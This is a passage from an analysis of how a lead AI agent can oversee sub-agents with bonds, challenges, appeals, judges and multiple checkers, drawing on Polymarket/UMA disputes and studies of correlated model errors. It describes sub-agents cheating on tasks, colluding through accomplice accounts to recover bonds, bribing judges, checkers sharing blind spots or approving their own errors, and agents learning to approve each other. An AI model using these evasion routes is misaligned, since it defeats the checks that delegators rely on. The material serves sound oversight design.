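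Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected this subsidy because a challenger on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not it reads the data. The subsidy works if the lead agent has another reason to trust the challenger, for example if it is an auditing firm with a reputation to protect. If the challenger is a stranger, the lead agent also has to plant errors.

A small subsidy also does little to reduce cheating. Suppose funded challengers check a random 10% of migrations. Checkers who work for bounties then find fewer unclaimed errors, so they cut back until about 20% of migrations are checked in total. Sub-agents still cheat on roughly one migration in thirty. Cheating stops only when the funded checks alone cover more than 20% of migrations, and the bounty checkers then have nothing to find.

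### When a cheat challenges itself

So far we have assumed that a sub-agent loses its whole bond when a challenge succeeds. But if it challenges itself from a second account and wins, it gets back whatever the system pays the challenger and loses only the rest. Lee reports that most rollups pay challengers nearly all of the bond.

The cheat may not even need a second account. Lee describes an auction in which the cheat sells honest challengers the right to finish their dispute first. Suppose winning is worth between $140 and $150 to each of nine bidders. If bids are spread evenly over that range, the highest bidder pays $148 on average and keeps about $1 before its own costs, so the cheat recovers almost the whole bond from the people who caught it.

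Lee and colleagues looked for rules that meet two goals at once: honest challengers don't lose money on average, and a cheat loses at least a fixed part of its bond, even with help from accomplices. If only the first successful challenger gets paid, the outcome depends on who decides the order:

- **The cheat decides.** It sells first place to its own accomplice, so honest challengers never win and always lose the cost of checking.
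- **An outsider sells first place.** Challengers bid until almost nothing of the reward is left, and the winner can't recover what it spent on finding the error.
- **Chance decides.** Honest challengers can break even only if the reward covers everyone's checking costs.

Paying every successful challenger an equal share removes the race. Let B be the bond, α the share of it that goes to challengers, N the number of challengers and C the cost of each challenge. A fraction φ of the challengers work for the cheat, and the cheat should lose at least a fraction η of its bond. Both goals hold if

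NC / B ≤ α ≤ (1 − η) / φ

and α is at most 1. The left side ensures that each challenger gets back its costs, and the right side limits how much the accomplices can recover. Suppose ten challengers spend $5 each, four of them work for the cheat, and the cheat should lose at least 80% of its $150 bond. The share then has to lie between 33% and 50%.

| Share paid to challengers | Each challenger receives | Accomplices recover | Cheat loses |
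|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.00 | $12 | $138 |
| 33% | $5.00 | $20 | $130 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $30 | $120 |
| 100% | $15.00 | $60 | $90 |

The system has to destroy the rest of the bond, or at least keep it away from everyone in the dispute. The destroyed part is the only loss a cheat can't avoid by adding accounts. If the cheat owned all the winning challengers, it would still lose $75 with a 50% share, but nothing with a 100% share. A partial refund also requires more frequent checks. If a cheat loses $120 instead of $150, the chance of catching it must be at least 25% to deter it, up from 20%.

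Lee and colleagues say that the necessary bond can depend only on the number of accomplices, however many honest challengers join. This is true only while accomplices make up more than 1 − η of the group, or 20% in the example. Whether or not they do, a $150 bond can't repay more than 30 challengers.

It also helps if challengers first publish only a hash and reveal their objections after the deadline, because the cheat then doesn't know whether it needs to challenge itself to win back the reward. Lee recommends a procedure of this kind. Committed audits avoid this problem because the lead agent takes the bond itself, which leaves no reward to win back.

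### Spreading a limited budget

A lead agent with many kinds of jobs has to decide how to divide its checks among them. This is an old question in arms control. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) cites a 1994 model by Kilgour and Avenhaus of how an inspector should divide limited inspections among several independent parties.

For deliberate cheating, each job has a threshold checking rate, equal to what the sub-agent saves by cheating divided by its bond. Checking less often than this catches some cheats but deters none, so splitting the checking budget evenly across jobs can waste most of it. Suppose the lead agent also delegates a payroll import and the clean-up of a mailing list, and every sub-agent cheats whenever it would profit.

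| Job | Saving from cheating | Bond | Cost of a check | Loss from an error | Share to check | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer migration | $30 | $150 | $5 | $400 | 21% | $1.05 |
| Payroll import | $60 | $150 | $10 | $2,000 | 42% | $4.20 |
| Mailing list | $10 | $50 | $5 | $20 | 21% | $1.05 |

With $5.25 to spend on one job of each kind, the lead agent can protect the migration and the payroll and accept a $20 loss on the mailing list. If it instead spends $1.75 on each job, it checks only 17.5% of payroll imports, so cheating on the payroll costs the sub-agent $26.25 on average but saves it $60. The undetected faults then cost the lead agent $1,650 per import. If the payroll sub-agent could post a larger bond of $300, checking 21% of its jobs would be enough to deter cheating, and protecting all three jobs would cost $4.20.

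Honest mistakes need a different rule, because the threat of an audit doesn't prevent them. If honest sub-agents get 5% of migrations wrong and the lead agent checks 21%, almost 4% of all migrations are wrong but accepted, at an average cost of $15.80 per job. The lead agent should check every migration, at $5 each. In general, a check is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake times the loss that catching it would prevent is greater than the cost of the check.

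*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) derives a formula for dividing supervised work among tasks when supervision is scarce. It assigns the most to tasks that the worker gets right about 75% of the time. Reviewers rarely find anything to correct in a very good worker's output and have too much to redo in a very poor one's. The formula ignores that some errors cause more damage than others and assumes that workers don't cheat on purpose, so it would be a poor guide to the payroll import.

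Azevedo's minimum for review capacity is more useful here. If a worker is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the work they examine, and the delegator wants 80% of results to be right, then reviewers have to examine at least 85% of the work, however the reviews are allocated. For the migration, where a check finds every fault, raising the share of correct results from 95% to 99% requires checking at least 80% of jobs.

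These calculations need the worker's true error rate, and good checking can hide it. In another of Azevedo's examples, a worker is right 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of the delivered results are right. A delegator that sees only the delivered results might decide that the worker no longer needs much review. The lead agent should record how many faults each data set had before anyone corrected them, and use those figures to decide how often to check.

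## Ruling on a disputed result

A checker reviewing the new data set objects to forty records on the exceptions list. Under the rules, if a joining date makes no sense, the sub-agent uses the date of the customer's first invoice, and the checker says it should have done so here. The sub-agent replies that the rule doesn't cover these customers because they have only credit notes. Somebody has to decide whether a credit note counts as an invoice, and that decision determines what happens to the $150 bond.

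A bond deters cheating less when the judge is often wrong, even if checkers do their work. Suppose a challenger disputes 30% of faulty migrations and 10% of correct ones. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a sub-agent that cheats loses its bond in 24% of cases and an honest one in 2%, so the bond must exceed $30 / (0.24 − 0.02), or about $136. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, those rates become 18% and 4%, and the bond must exceed about $214.

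### Who can judge

A program is the cheapest way to settle a dispute, and it always gives the same ruling for the same inputs. It needs conditions a computer can apply and inputs neither side can alter. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, uses a program for bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise. The program compares two average prices from the same data feed, and no one can dispute the result. A program could also settle most disputes about the migration, but it can't decide whether a credit note counts as an invoice unless someone has already programmed the answer.

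A trusted party can deal with that question by asking why the rule mentions invoices, and it can give reasons for its ruling. To rule correctly, it must understand the subject and have nothing to gain from either outcome, which excludes a lead agent that would keep the bond. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange that competes with Polymarket, rules on disputes itself (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*).

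Strangers who don't trust the same arbitrator can draw a panel at random. Kleros, a blockchain dispute service, draws jurors from people who deposit its currency, and larger deposits give a better chance of selection. A panel improves on its members only if they are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. Five judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority in 84% of cases. If a case is so confusing that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in 32% of cases. Someone who holds 30% of the deposits has a 16% chance of getting a majority on a panel of five, but less than 2% on a panel of 25.

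In a vote weighted by money, everyone who holds a certain token can vote on the dispute, instead of only people drawn at random. This works only if the owners of most of the voting tokens are honest or would lose more from a wrong ruling than they would gain. UMA's stated condition for its own system is that buying 51% of the tokens must cost more than an attacker could earn by corrupting the vote. People who already own many tokens don't have to buy them, although a scandal could lower their value.

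An AI model can read the evidence and rule within minutes for very little money. It needs complete evidence, and it must not follow instructions that a party has hidden in it. The lead agent also needs a way to measure how often the model is right.

### When an appeal doesn't pay

The Operator protocol relies on appeals to new judges to correct bad rulings. Shi and Joo write that exposing an error must have a positive expected value "at every level of recursion", but the formula beneath this sentence requires something weaker:

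Σ δᵗ (Pₜ Bₜ − Fₜ) > 0

Here t is the round number, starting from zero, and δ is a discount factor that gives later rounds less weight. Pₜ is the chance that the challenge succeeds, Bₜ the bond that the challenger can win and Fₜ the cost of the challenge. Shi and Joo define P as the chance of a demonstrable error, which is the same if judges recognise every error they are shown. Because the formula adds up the rounds, the total can be positive even when some rounds make a loss.

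Suppose the sub-agent is wrong about the credit notes and δ is 0.9. Each appeal needs a longer argument and a larger panel, so the cost triples every round.

| Round | Chance of success | Bond to win | Cost | Expected gain | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to the result | 10% | $150 | $5 | $10 | $10.00 |
| First appeal | 20% | $100 | $15 | $5 | $4.50 |
| Second appeal | 25% | $160 | $45 | −$5 | −$4.05 |

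The sum is $10.45, so the formula holds. A challenger disputes the result and loses because the first judge makes a mistake. The first appeal is also worth making, but the second judge repeats the mistake. A second appeal would cost $45 for an average return of $40, so nobody makes it. The window closes, the wrong ruling becomes final and the sub-agent gets its bond back.

Profits from earlier rounds don't give anyone a reason to make the second appeal, because appealing doesn't earn them. Reapplying the formula at each round, counting only the remaining rounds, would reveal the problem in this example. Even then, the formula could miss a loss in one round if a later round's profit offset it, which is acceptable only if the same challenger expects to stay for both.

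The example depends on the low chances of success. If anyone could see that the ruling was wrong, the chance of winning the second appeal would be close to 100%, and paying $45 for a likely $160 would be worthwhile. Appeals therefore correct obvious mistakes well, but they fail when the challenger is right and can't count on the next judge to agree.

The missing appeal also affects the judges. If the second judge knows that nobody will challenge its ruling, its $160 bond is safe whatever it decides. The first judge then has to worry about what the second will decide rather than what is correct. Some judge must always rule last, and that judge needs a reason other than fear of an appeal to rule correctly. In a rollup, Ethereum makes the final ruling by recomputing the disputed step. Shi and Joo also allow disputes to move up to a more secure system, but a blockchain cannot compute what the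 lead agent meant by "invoice".

Another problem is that the falsification condition for judges leaves out what a judge could earn in bribes for ruling wrongly. The sub-agent would pay up to $150 to save its own bond. If a wrong ruling has a 25% chance of costing the judge its $160 bond, the judge expects to lose $40, so the judge and the sub-agent both gain from a bribe of $100. To deter a bribe of $150, the judge's bond would have to exceed $600.

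Larger bonds at each round would make appeals profitable, but the bonds soon become absurdly large for a $50 job. If costs keep tripling, the fifth appeal costs $1,215, and with a 25% chance of success the bond has to exceed $4,860. Shi and Joo suggest destroying a larger share of the judges' deposits each round unless a later judge upholds the ruling. This punishes bad judges but doesn't reward anyone for appealing. The lead agent can do better by keeping the sub-agent's bond locked until the last ruling and adding it to the prize. The second appeal would then return an average of $77.50 (25% of $310) for the same $45 cost.

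### Judges who are paid to agree

If no higher judge can say who was right, a system can pay judges for agreeing with one another. The economist Thomas Schelling studied games in which people win by making the same choice without communicating. For example, two people who have to meet in New York might both go to Times Square at noon because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. Kleros and UMA assume that the focal point in a dispute is the truth, so a judge who wants to match the others should vote honestly.

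UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the voting system that UMA released in 2023, which counts a vote as correct if it matches the majority. A voter loses 0.1% of its deposited tokens for each wrong or missed vote, and those tokens go to the voters who voted correctly. A voter with 10,000 tokens therefore loses 10 for voting with the minority. If the losing and absent voters hold a fifth of all deposited tokens, the same voter would gain 2.5 for voting with the majority.

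Suppose the voter has read the evidence and knows the answer is "No", but thinks there is a 60% chance that the majority will say "Yes". The voter loses an average of 5 tokens by voting honestly and 2.5 by voting "Yes". With these payments, a voter who cares only about tokens should always vote for the result it considers more likely, and use its own opinion only as a clue to what others think.

Hochgürtel (2026) argues in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that this makes the majority's ruling an unreliable guide to the truth. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would usually have settled, so many disputes have no focal point. Where one exists, it may be a shared prejudice or a rule of thumb such as splitting the difference. Voters then have a reason to follow it even if they know it is wrong, so an incorrect ruling can be stable.

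UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* replies that secret voting leaves voters with only their own judgment. UMA uses the same commit-and-reveal voting as the Operator protocol, but secrecy doesn't stop voters from guessing how others will vote or announcing their own votes. Barron's (2026) describes a bet about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping whose price seemed to move because someone with roughly 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" on the chat service Discord.

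Rewarding judges for agreeing with the majority also lets them avoid work. If nine out of ten challenges to a migration succeed, a judge can rule for the challenger every time without opening the data and still match the majority in most cases. The lead agent can discourage this by including some disputes whose answers it already knows and, for those, rewarding judges for correct rulings instead of agreement.

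Hochgürtel concludes that these rulings are not arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce under the New York Convention. This hardly matters for the $150 bond, because the contract that holds the money pays the winner automatically. A lead agent that also wants the rest of its $400 back would have to go to court, where the vote might not help.

### UMA and Polymarket

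Polymarket has tested this kind of judge on a larger scale than any other system in this account. Polymarket explains the procedure in its documentation:

1. Once the outcome of an event is known, anyone can propose a result and post a bond, typically $750.
2. Others have two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the result is final.
3. After a first dispute, somebody makes a new proposal, which again stands unless someone disputes it.
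4. After a second dispute, both sides present evidence on Discord for one or two days.
5. Holders of UMA's token vote for about two days. A disputed bet takes four to six days in all.

Under the system's launch settings, a vote counts only if voters use at least 5 million tokens and holders of 65% of all deposited tokens agree. Otherwise the question moves to the next round. An emergency procedure can bypass the vote if the system breaks down.

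With equal bonds, a challenger who wanted only the other side's $750 would have to expect to win more than half the time. In practice, people who bet on the outcome have a stronger reason to object, which helps expose errors. The migration has no such bettors, and a $750 bond would be 15 times the sub-agent's fee.

Disputes were rare at first. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) counted 558 disputed markets (single questions that people bet on) among the 140,582 that Polymarket listed up to late October 2025, or about one in 250. The number grew quickly in 2026. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported more than 1,150 disputes by mid-May, over eight a day and already more than in all of 2025. The 230 contracts disputed in April had a trading volume of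 more than $1 billion, according to *Nine Anonymous Wallets Now Decide $5 Billion In Polymarket Bets* (Briefs, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg analysis. More disputes don't necessarily mean a higher rate, since Polymarket has grown too.

### A suit and a mineral deal

One of the best-known disputes was over a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. At a NATO summit in June he wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. News organisations including the BBC called this a suit, but some bettors objected that it lacked a tie and matching pieces. People proposed and disputed both answers. UMA's voters chose "No", and the market, which had more than $200 million in trades, closed on that answer on 8 July.

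Traders accused the large token holders of manipulation, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied. One successful bettor, quoted in *'This Isn't Decentralized,' Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy's Suit Controversy Unfolds*, blamed the penalties for pushing people to "vote with the perceived majority". The votes alone can't settle the argument, because someone who honestly thought the jacket was not part of a suit would have voted the same way as someone following the crowd.

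The question was at fault because it didn't define "suit". The same thing happened in June 2026 with a market on peace with Iran. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the rules required a "permanent" peace, but the parties had reached an interim agreement. A judge in such a case has to choose a definition after people have placed their bets, and some will lose money because of that choice. The lead agent's rule has the same defect because it doesn't define "invoice". The lead agent can avoid the dispute by adding "or first credit note" to the rule before the work starts.

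The March 2025 ruling on a minerals deal was a clearer failure. In a market with about $7 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The two governments hadn't signed one, but UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes". Traders alleged that a single holder had used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure.

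A quarter of the votes is far short of the 65% that UMA requires, so many others must have voted "Yes" too. Some may have believed that answer was correct, and others may have expected a "Yes" majority and wanted to avoid the penalty. If so, a large holder can win without controlling the vote, as long as other voters expect it to win.

Losing bettors have also turned to the courts. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May. The market settled as "No", although Strategy told the American securities regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. The plaintiffs allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and are asking a trusted party, a judge in New York, to review the token holders' final decision.

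### Voters with money on the outcome

Osipovich and Kessler compared the voters with Polymarket's customers. According to Chepkova's summary of their analysis, at least 60% of active UMA voters were directly linked to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one in five disputes at least one voter had bet on the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

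Barron's found more conflicts. In a random sample of 50 markets that a UMA vote had settled over four months, 36 had voters with active bets on the outcome, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. The two investigations' findings may differ because many disputes end with the second proposal and never reach a vote, and those that do are probably more valuable and contentious.

Voting with your own bet doesn't prove dishonesty, since a person who believes the answer is "No" would both bet and vote that way. To tell belief from self-interest, an investigator would need cases where the evidence clearly contradicted the voter's bet. A perfect match between votes and bets in 36 markets is still troubling, because some of these voters must have learned something after betting that would have changed a neutral judge's mind.

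UMA's penalty is too small to deter voters who have bet on the result. A voter with $100,000 in tokens loses $100 for a wrong vote, so a bet that pays $1,000 is worth ten times the penalty if the vote can change the result. If the voters with bets win, the honest minority pays the penalty.

One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding a bet on them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout has a point, because people with money at stake read the rules closely, and a stranger who earns a few tokens per vote may not. But a delegator can get knowledge without the conflict by paying an expert the same fee whoever wins. For the migration, it could hire an accountant with no connection to either party.

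### AI models as judges

Wen and colleagues asked five AI models to settle the same disputes as Polymarket, using 259 disputed markets that had since closed. Each model searched the web, applied Polymarket's rules and answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Same result as Polymarket | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
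| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o with search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The first column measures how often a model agreed with UMA, even where UMA was wrong. A model would have scored a point for answering "Yes" to the mineral deal, although the correct answer was "No". If UMA were right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a model that agreed with it on 89.58% of them could be right on anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

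The test was also easier than it looks. Wen and colleagues describe a typical case as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a result. Under Polymarket's procedure, token holders vote only if the second proposal is also disputed, so they never voted in such a case. The models could also find news published after the decision, because the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt to ignore it. Wen and colleagues don't report how many markets ended in "No", so a judge that always said "No" might have scored well too.

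Even so, three models from different companies matched the final result in almost nine out of ten cases, so most of these disputes probably did have an answer that a careful reader could find. That counts against Hochgürtel's suggestion that most disputes have no focal point. All five models are old by now, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the evidence, but they still couldn't find a definition of "suit" in the rules because the rules don't contain one.

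Predicting disputes was much harder. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was correct 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that most disputes come from events and conflicting reports that aren't apparent from the rules' wording. A lead agent can ask a model to look for gaps in its conditions, but if the model finds none, the lead agent shouldn't assume that nobody else will.

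The lead agent can measure how often an AI judge rules correctly by building disputes from planted errors. It might take fifty migrations with a known fault and fifty without, have another model argue for each side, and count the correct rulings. If the judge gets 95 of the 100 right, the lead agent could let it decide first and send appeals to the accountant, who reasons differently. The cheaper AI judge would then handle most cases.

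### Outspending the honest side

A judge who is always right helps only if honest challengers can afford to bring disputes. If each dispute locks up a $150 deposit for a week, an honest challenger with $1,000 can fight only six at a time. An attacker that submits seven false results in the same week loses six bonds, worth $900, but the seventh result stands. This would lose money on migrations, where each shortcut saves $30, but it would pay if the seventh job were a payroll import that sent salaries to the attacker's account.

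The attacker can also use appeals against an honest sub-agent, because Shi and Joo set no maximum number of them. With a $20 deposit and one-week windows, a competitor could spend $200 on ten appeals and keep the sub-agent's fee and bond locked up for ten weeks. The sub-agent might run out of cash even if it won every appeal.

Badly designed rewards can increase the number of questions by giving people a reason to submit pointless ones. UMA's first voting system had this problem because it paid a fixed reward per vote, according to the blockchain software auditor OpenZeppelin (2022). UMA now pays by time instead, and voters can delete a question after ignoring it for four rounds.

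Newer designs for rollups try to keep the cost of defence low however much the attacker spends. Suppose an attacker posts 1,023 false results beside the one correct result. Disputing them one at a time, at a week each, would take almost 20 years, and disputing them all at once would require more than $153,000 in deposits. In a knockout tournament, each result is paired with one other per round, so most false results eliminate one another. The honest side needs only one deposit at a time and wins after ten rounds. Doubling the attacker's spending adds only one week of delay.

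Arbitrum's BoLD system aims to avoid even that delay by settling disputes between the correct result and all its rivals at the same time. Everyone who runs the program honestly gets the same result and would make the same moves, so any of them can make the next move for the whole side. A single move can also answer many rivals. The system limits the total time that disputes can delay a result. Honest participants must still deposit more money when the attacker does, but the deposits are meant to make the attack cost several times as much as the defence.

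Both designs need a computation that anyone can repeat exactly. They would work for the part of the migration that a program converts under fixed rules, but not for the credit notes, because two honest challengers could make different arguments and the weaker argument might lose. For the credit notes, the lead agent can limit each dispute to one appeal and make the loser pay the winner's costs. It can also treat a ruling as binding for every record that raises the same question, so that whether a credit note counts as an invoice is settled in one dispute instead of forty.

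## Choosing checkers that make different mistakes

A judge rules only on errors that somebody has pointed out. So far, we have assumed that a $5 check finds every fault, which is realistic when a program can compare every record. Finding other faults takes reading and judgement, for example when a free-text note changes how a customer should be billed. A checker built on a language model will miss some of these faults. The lead agent can hire several such checkers, but this helps only if some catch what others miss.

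### One objection or a majority

Suppose three checkers each catch half of the faulty migrations, independently of one another. If any one of them can raise a challenge alone, a fault gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time, so together they catch 87.5%. If two of the three must agree to a challenge, they catch 50%, the same as one checker alone. If, under that rule, one checker colludes with the sub-agent and stays silent, both of the others must notice the fault, and they catch 25%.

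A majority rule is better at preventing false alarms. Suppose each checker also objects to 10% of correct migrations.

| Who must object | Faults caught | Faults caught if one checker stays silent | Correct work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 75% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 50% | 25% | 2.8% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

If 5% of migrations are faulty, then in 1,000 jobs the any-one rule catches about 44 of the 50 faults and raises 257 false alarms, while the two-of-three rule catches 25 faults and raises 27 false alarms. The 19 extra faults caught by the any-one rule would have cost the lead agent about $7,500, and catching them takes about 250 extra disputes. The any-one rule is cheaper as long as a dispute costs less than about $30. A dispute over the migration should cost much less than that, because a checker who objects names a record that somebody can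 look up.

An objection should only open a dispute, though, as it already does in the Operator protocol. If an objection automatically meant losing the bond, honest sub-agents would lose their bonds on 27% of jobs, and a single hostile checker could make them lose every bond.

### When checkers miss the same errors

The 87.5% figure depends on the three checkers being independent. Suppose instead that on a share r of jobs either all three always object or none does, and that they are independent on the rest. In this simple model, r is also the correlation between any two checkers.

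| r | Faults caught, any one | False alarms, any one | Faults caught, two of three | False alarms, two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 27.1% | 50% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 23.7% | 50% | 4.2% |
| 0.56 | 66.5% | 17.5% | 50% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, the lead agent uses three checkers but gets the same result as using one. Under the two-of-three rule, correlation between these checkers' mistakes doesn't change how many faults they catch, but it removes the protection against false alarms.

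### How alike the errors of language models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers.

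These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They matter most to a lead agent that gives two sub-agents the same job and compares the results, because two wrong results will often match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar 130 models were after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. (Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions.) The remaining similarity still rose with ability, even between models from different developers. They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after correcting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a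 small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

The models in both studies are old by now, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A common formula turns such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a panel of n:

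effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three, the result is 1.4. Using models from different companies made little difference. Leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, and three Gemini models had 0.40. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety questions.

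*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate to each other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel.

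An average can also understate the value of a checker that helps in only a few cases. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), for example, adding a source of evidence other than a language model may be valuable mostly when the panel is closely split.

### Models accept their own mistakes

The checker most like the sub-agent is another copy of the same model. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered and then judged its own answer in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

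To test whether the models were just lenient with everyone, Jin and colleagues had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying who had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. If a model accepts half of the comparable errors made by others, it would accept between 70% and 90% of its own at those ratios.

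When a model reworked a question without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, 79% of the time. A narrower test worked better. The model first named the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival one, then looked for only that difference without seeing either answer. This test was still unreliable, overturning 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones.

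Images are harder for these models than customer records, and larger models may behave differently. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text, across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Results improved most when a model from another family checked the work, and least when a model checked its own. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checking may add little because newer reasoning models already check themselves while they work. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3.

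However, a model's tendency to accept its own solutions isn't fixed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions when trained specifically to do so.

### A study that found little overlap

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found a more encouraging result. They had models judge whether an agent's work met one concrete requirement at a time, in 2,458 cases that people had labelled. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding work.

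Part of the conflict with the other studies comes from the choice of measure. These judges were right about 85% to 95% of the time, so they had few errors to share. If overlap is the number of items both judges get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong, independent judges with these accuracies would have overlapped by about 4% and 7%. The observed figures are three to four times higher. On the same scale, the three newer models in Hossain and colleagues' test overlapped by about 45%. The correlations are roughly 0.2 for these judges and 0.56 for those models, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference.

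One possible explanation is that the judges differ in strictness. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict about coding work and often objected to things the requirement didn't demand, while the other two were permissive and overlooked missing steps. A false alarm and a missed fault can't occur on the same case, so a strict judge and a permissive one will share few errors even if they have the same blind spots. The lead agent should therefore compare which faults two checkers miss, and count false alarms separately.

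The tasks differ too. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or a matter of taste, and two groups of people labelled every case. When judges choose the better of two responses, a shared preference or a wrong answer key is more likely to affect the results. If the key is wrong in 3% of cases, three judges who get those cases right will appear to make the same mistakes. The migration's conditions are closer to Peng and colleagues' concrete requirements, which is a reason to expect the checkers' mistakes to overlap less there, though still more than they would by chance.

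### One review from each of two models

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested a lead agent's choice between getting a second review from the same model and getting one from a different model. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, probably all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a new session, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%), a statistically significant difference.

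The two models still missed many of the same errors. In that comparison, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85. Independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have found about 96.

It's unclear whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. The single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. A mixed pair is still a reasonable default when the lead agent doesn't know which model is better.

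There are other reasons for caution. Song is the only author, and nobody independently reviewed the planted errors. Song excluded 14 failed calls, and also one run of self-reviews because its findings may not have been unedited model output. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check them against. The 56.7% is also the highest result from several possible pairings. The lowest was 44.7%, while pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. A program matched findings to errors, and nobody checked the results by hand.

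False alarms were common. Only about 30% of the problems that Claude and GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real faults that nobody had planted. A checker with that record can't afford to put down a deposit on every problem it finds, so it has to confirm each one before challenging. The budget for checking should include that work.

### Checkers who learn to approve each other

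Checkers can also stop catching errors because they have learned that approval is rewarded. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studies a game in which two agents each complete a task and then check the other's work, for ten rounds. The agents may accept work only after reading its complete log, but the log is too long to send, so they must always reject it.

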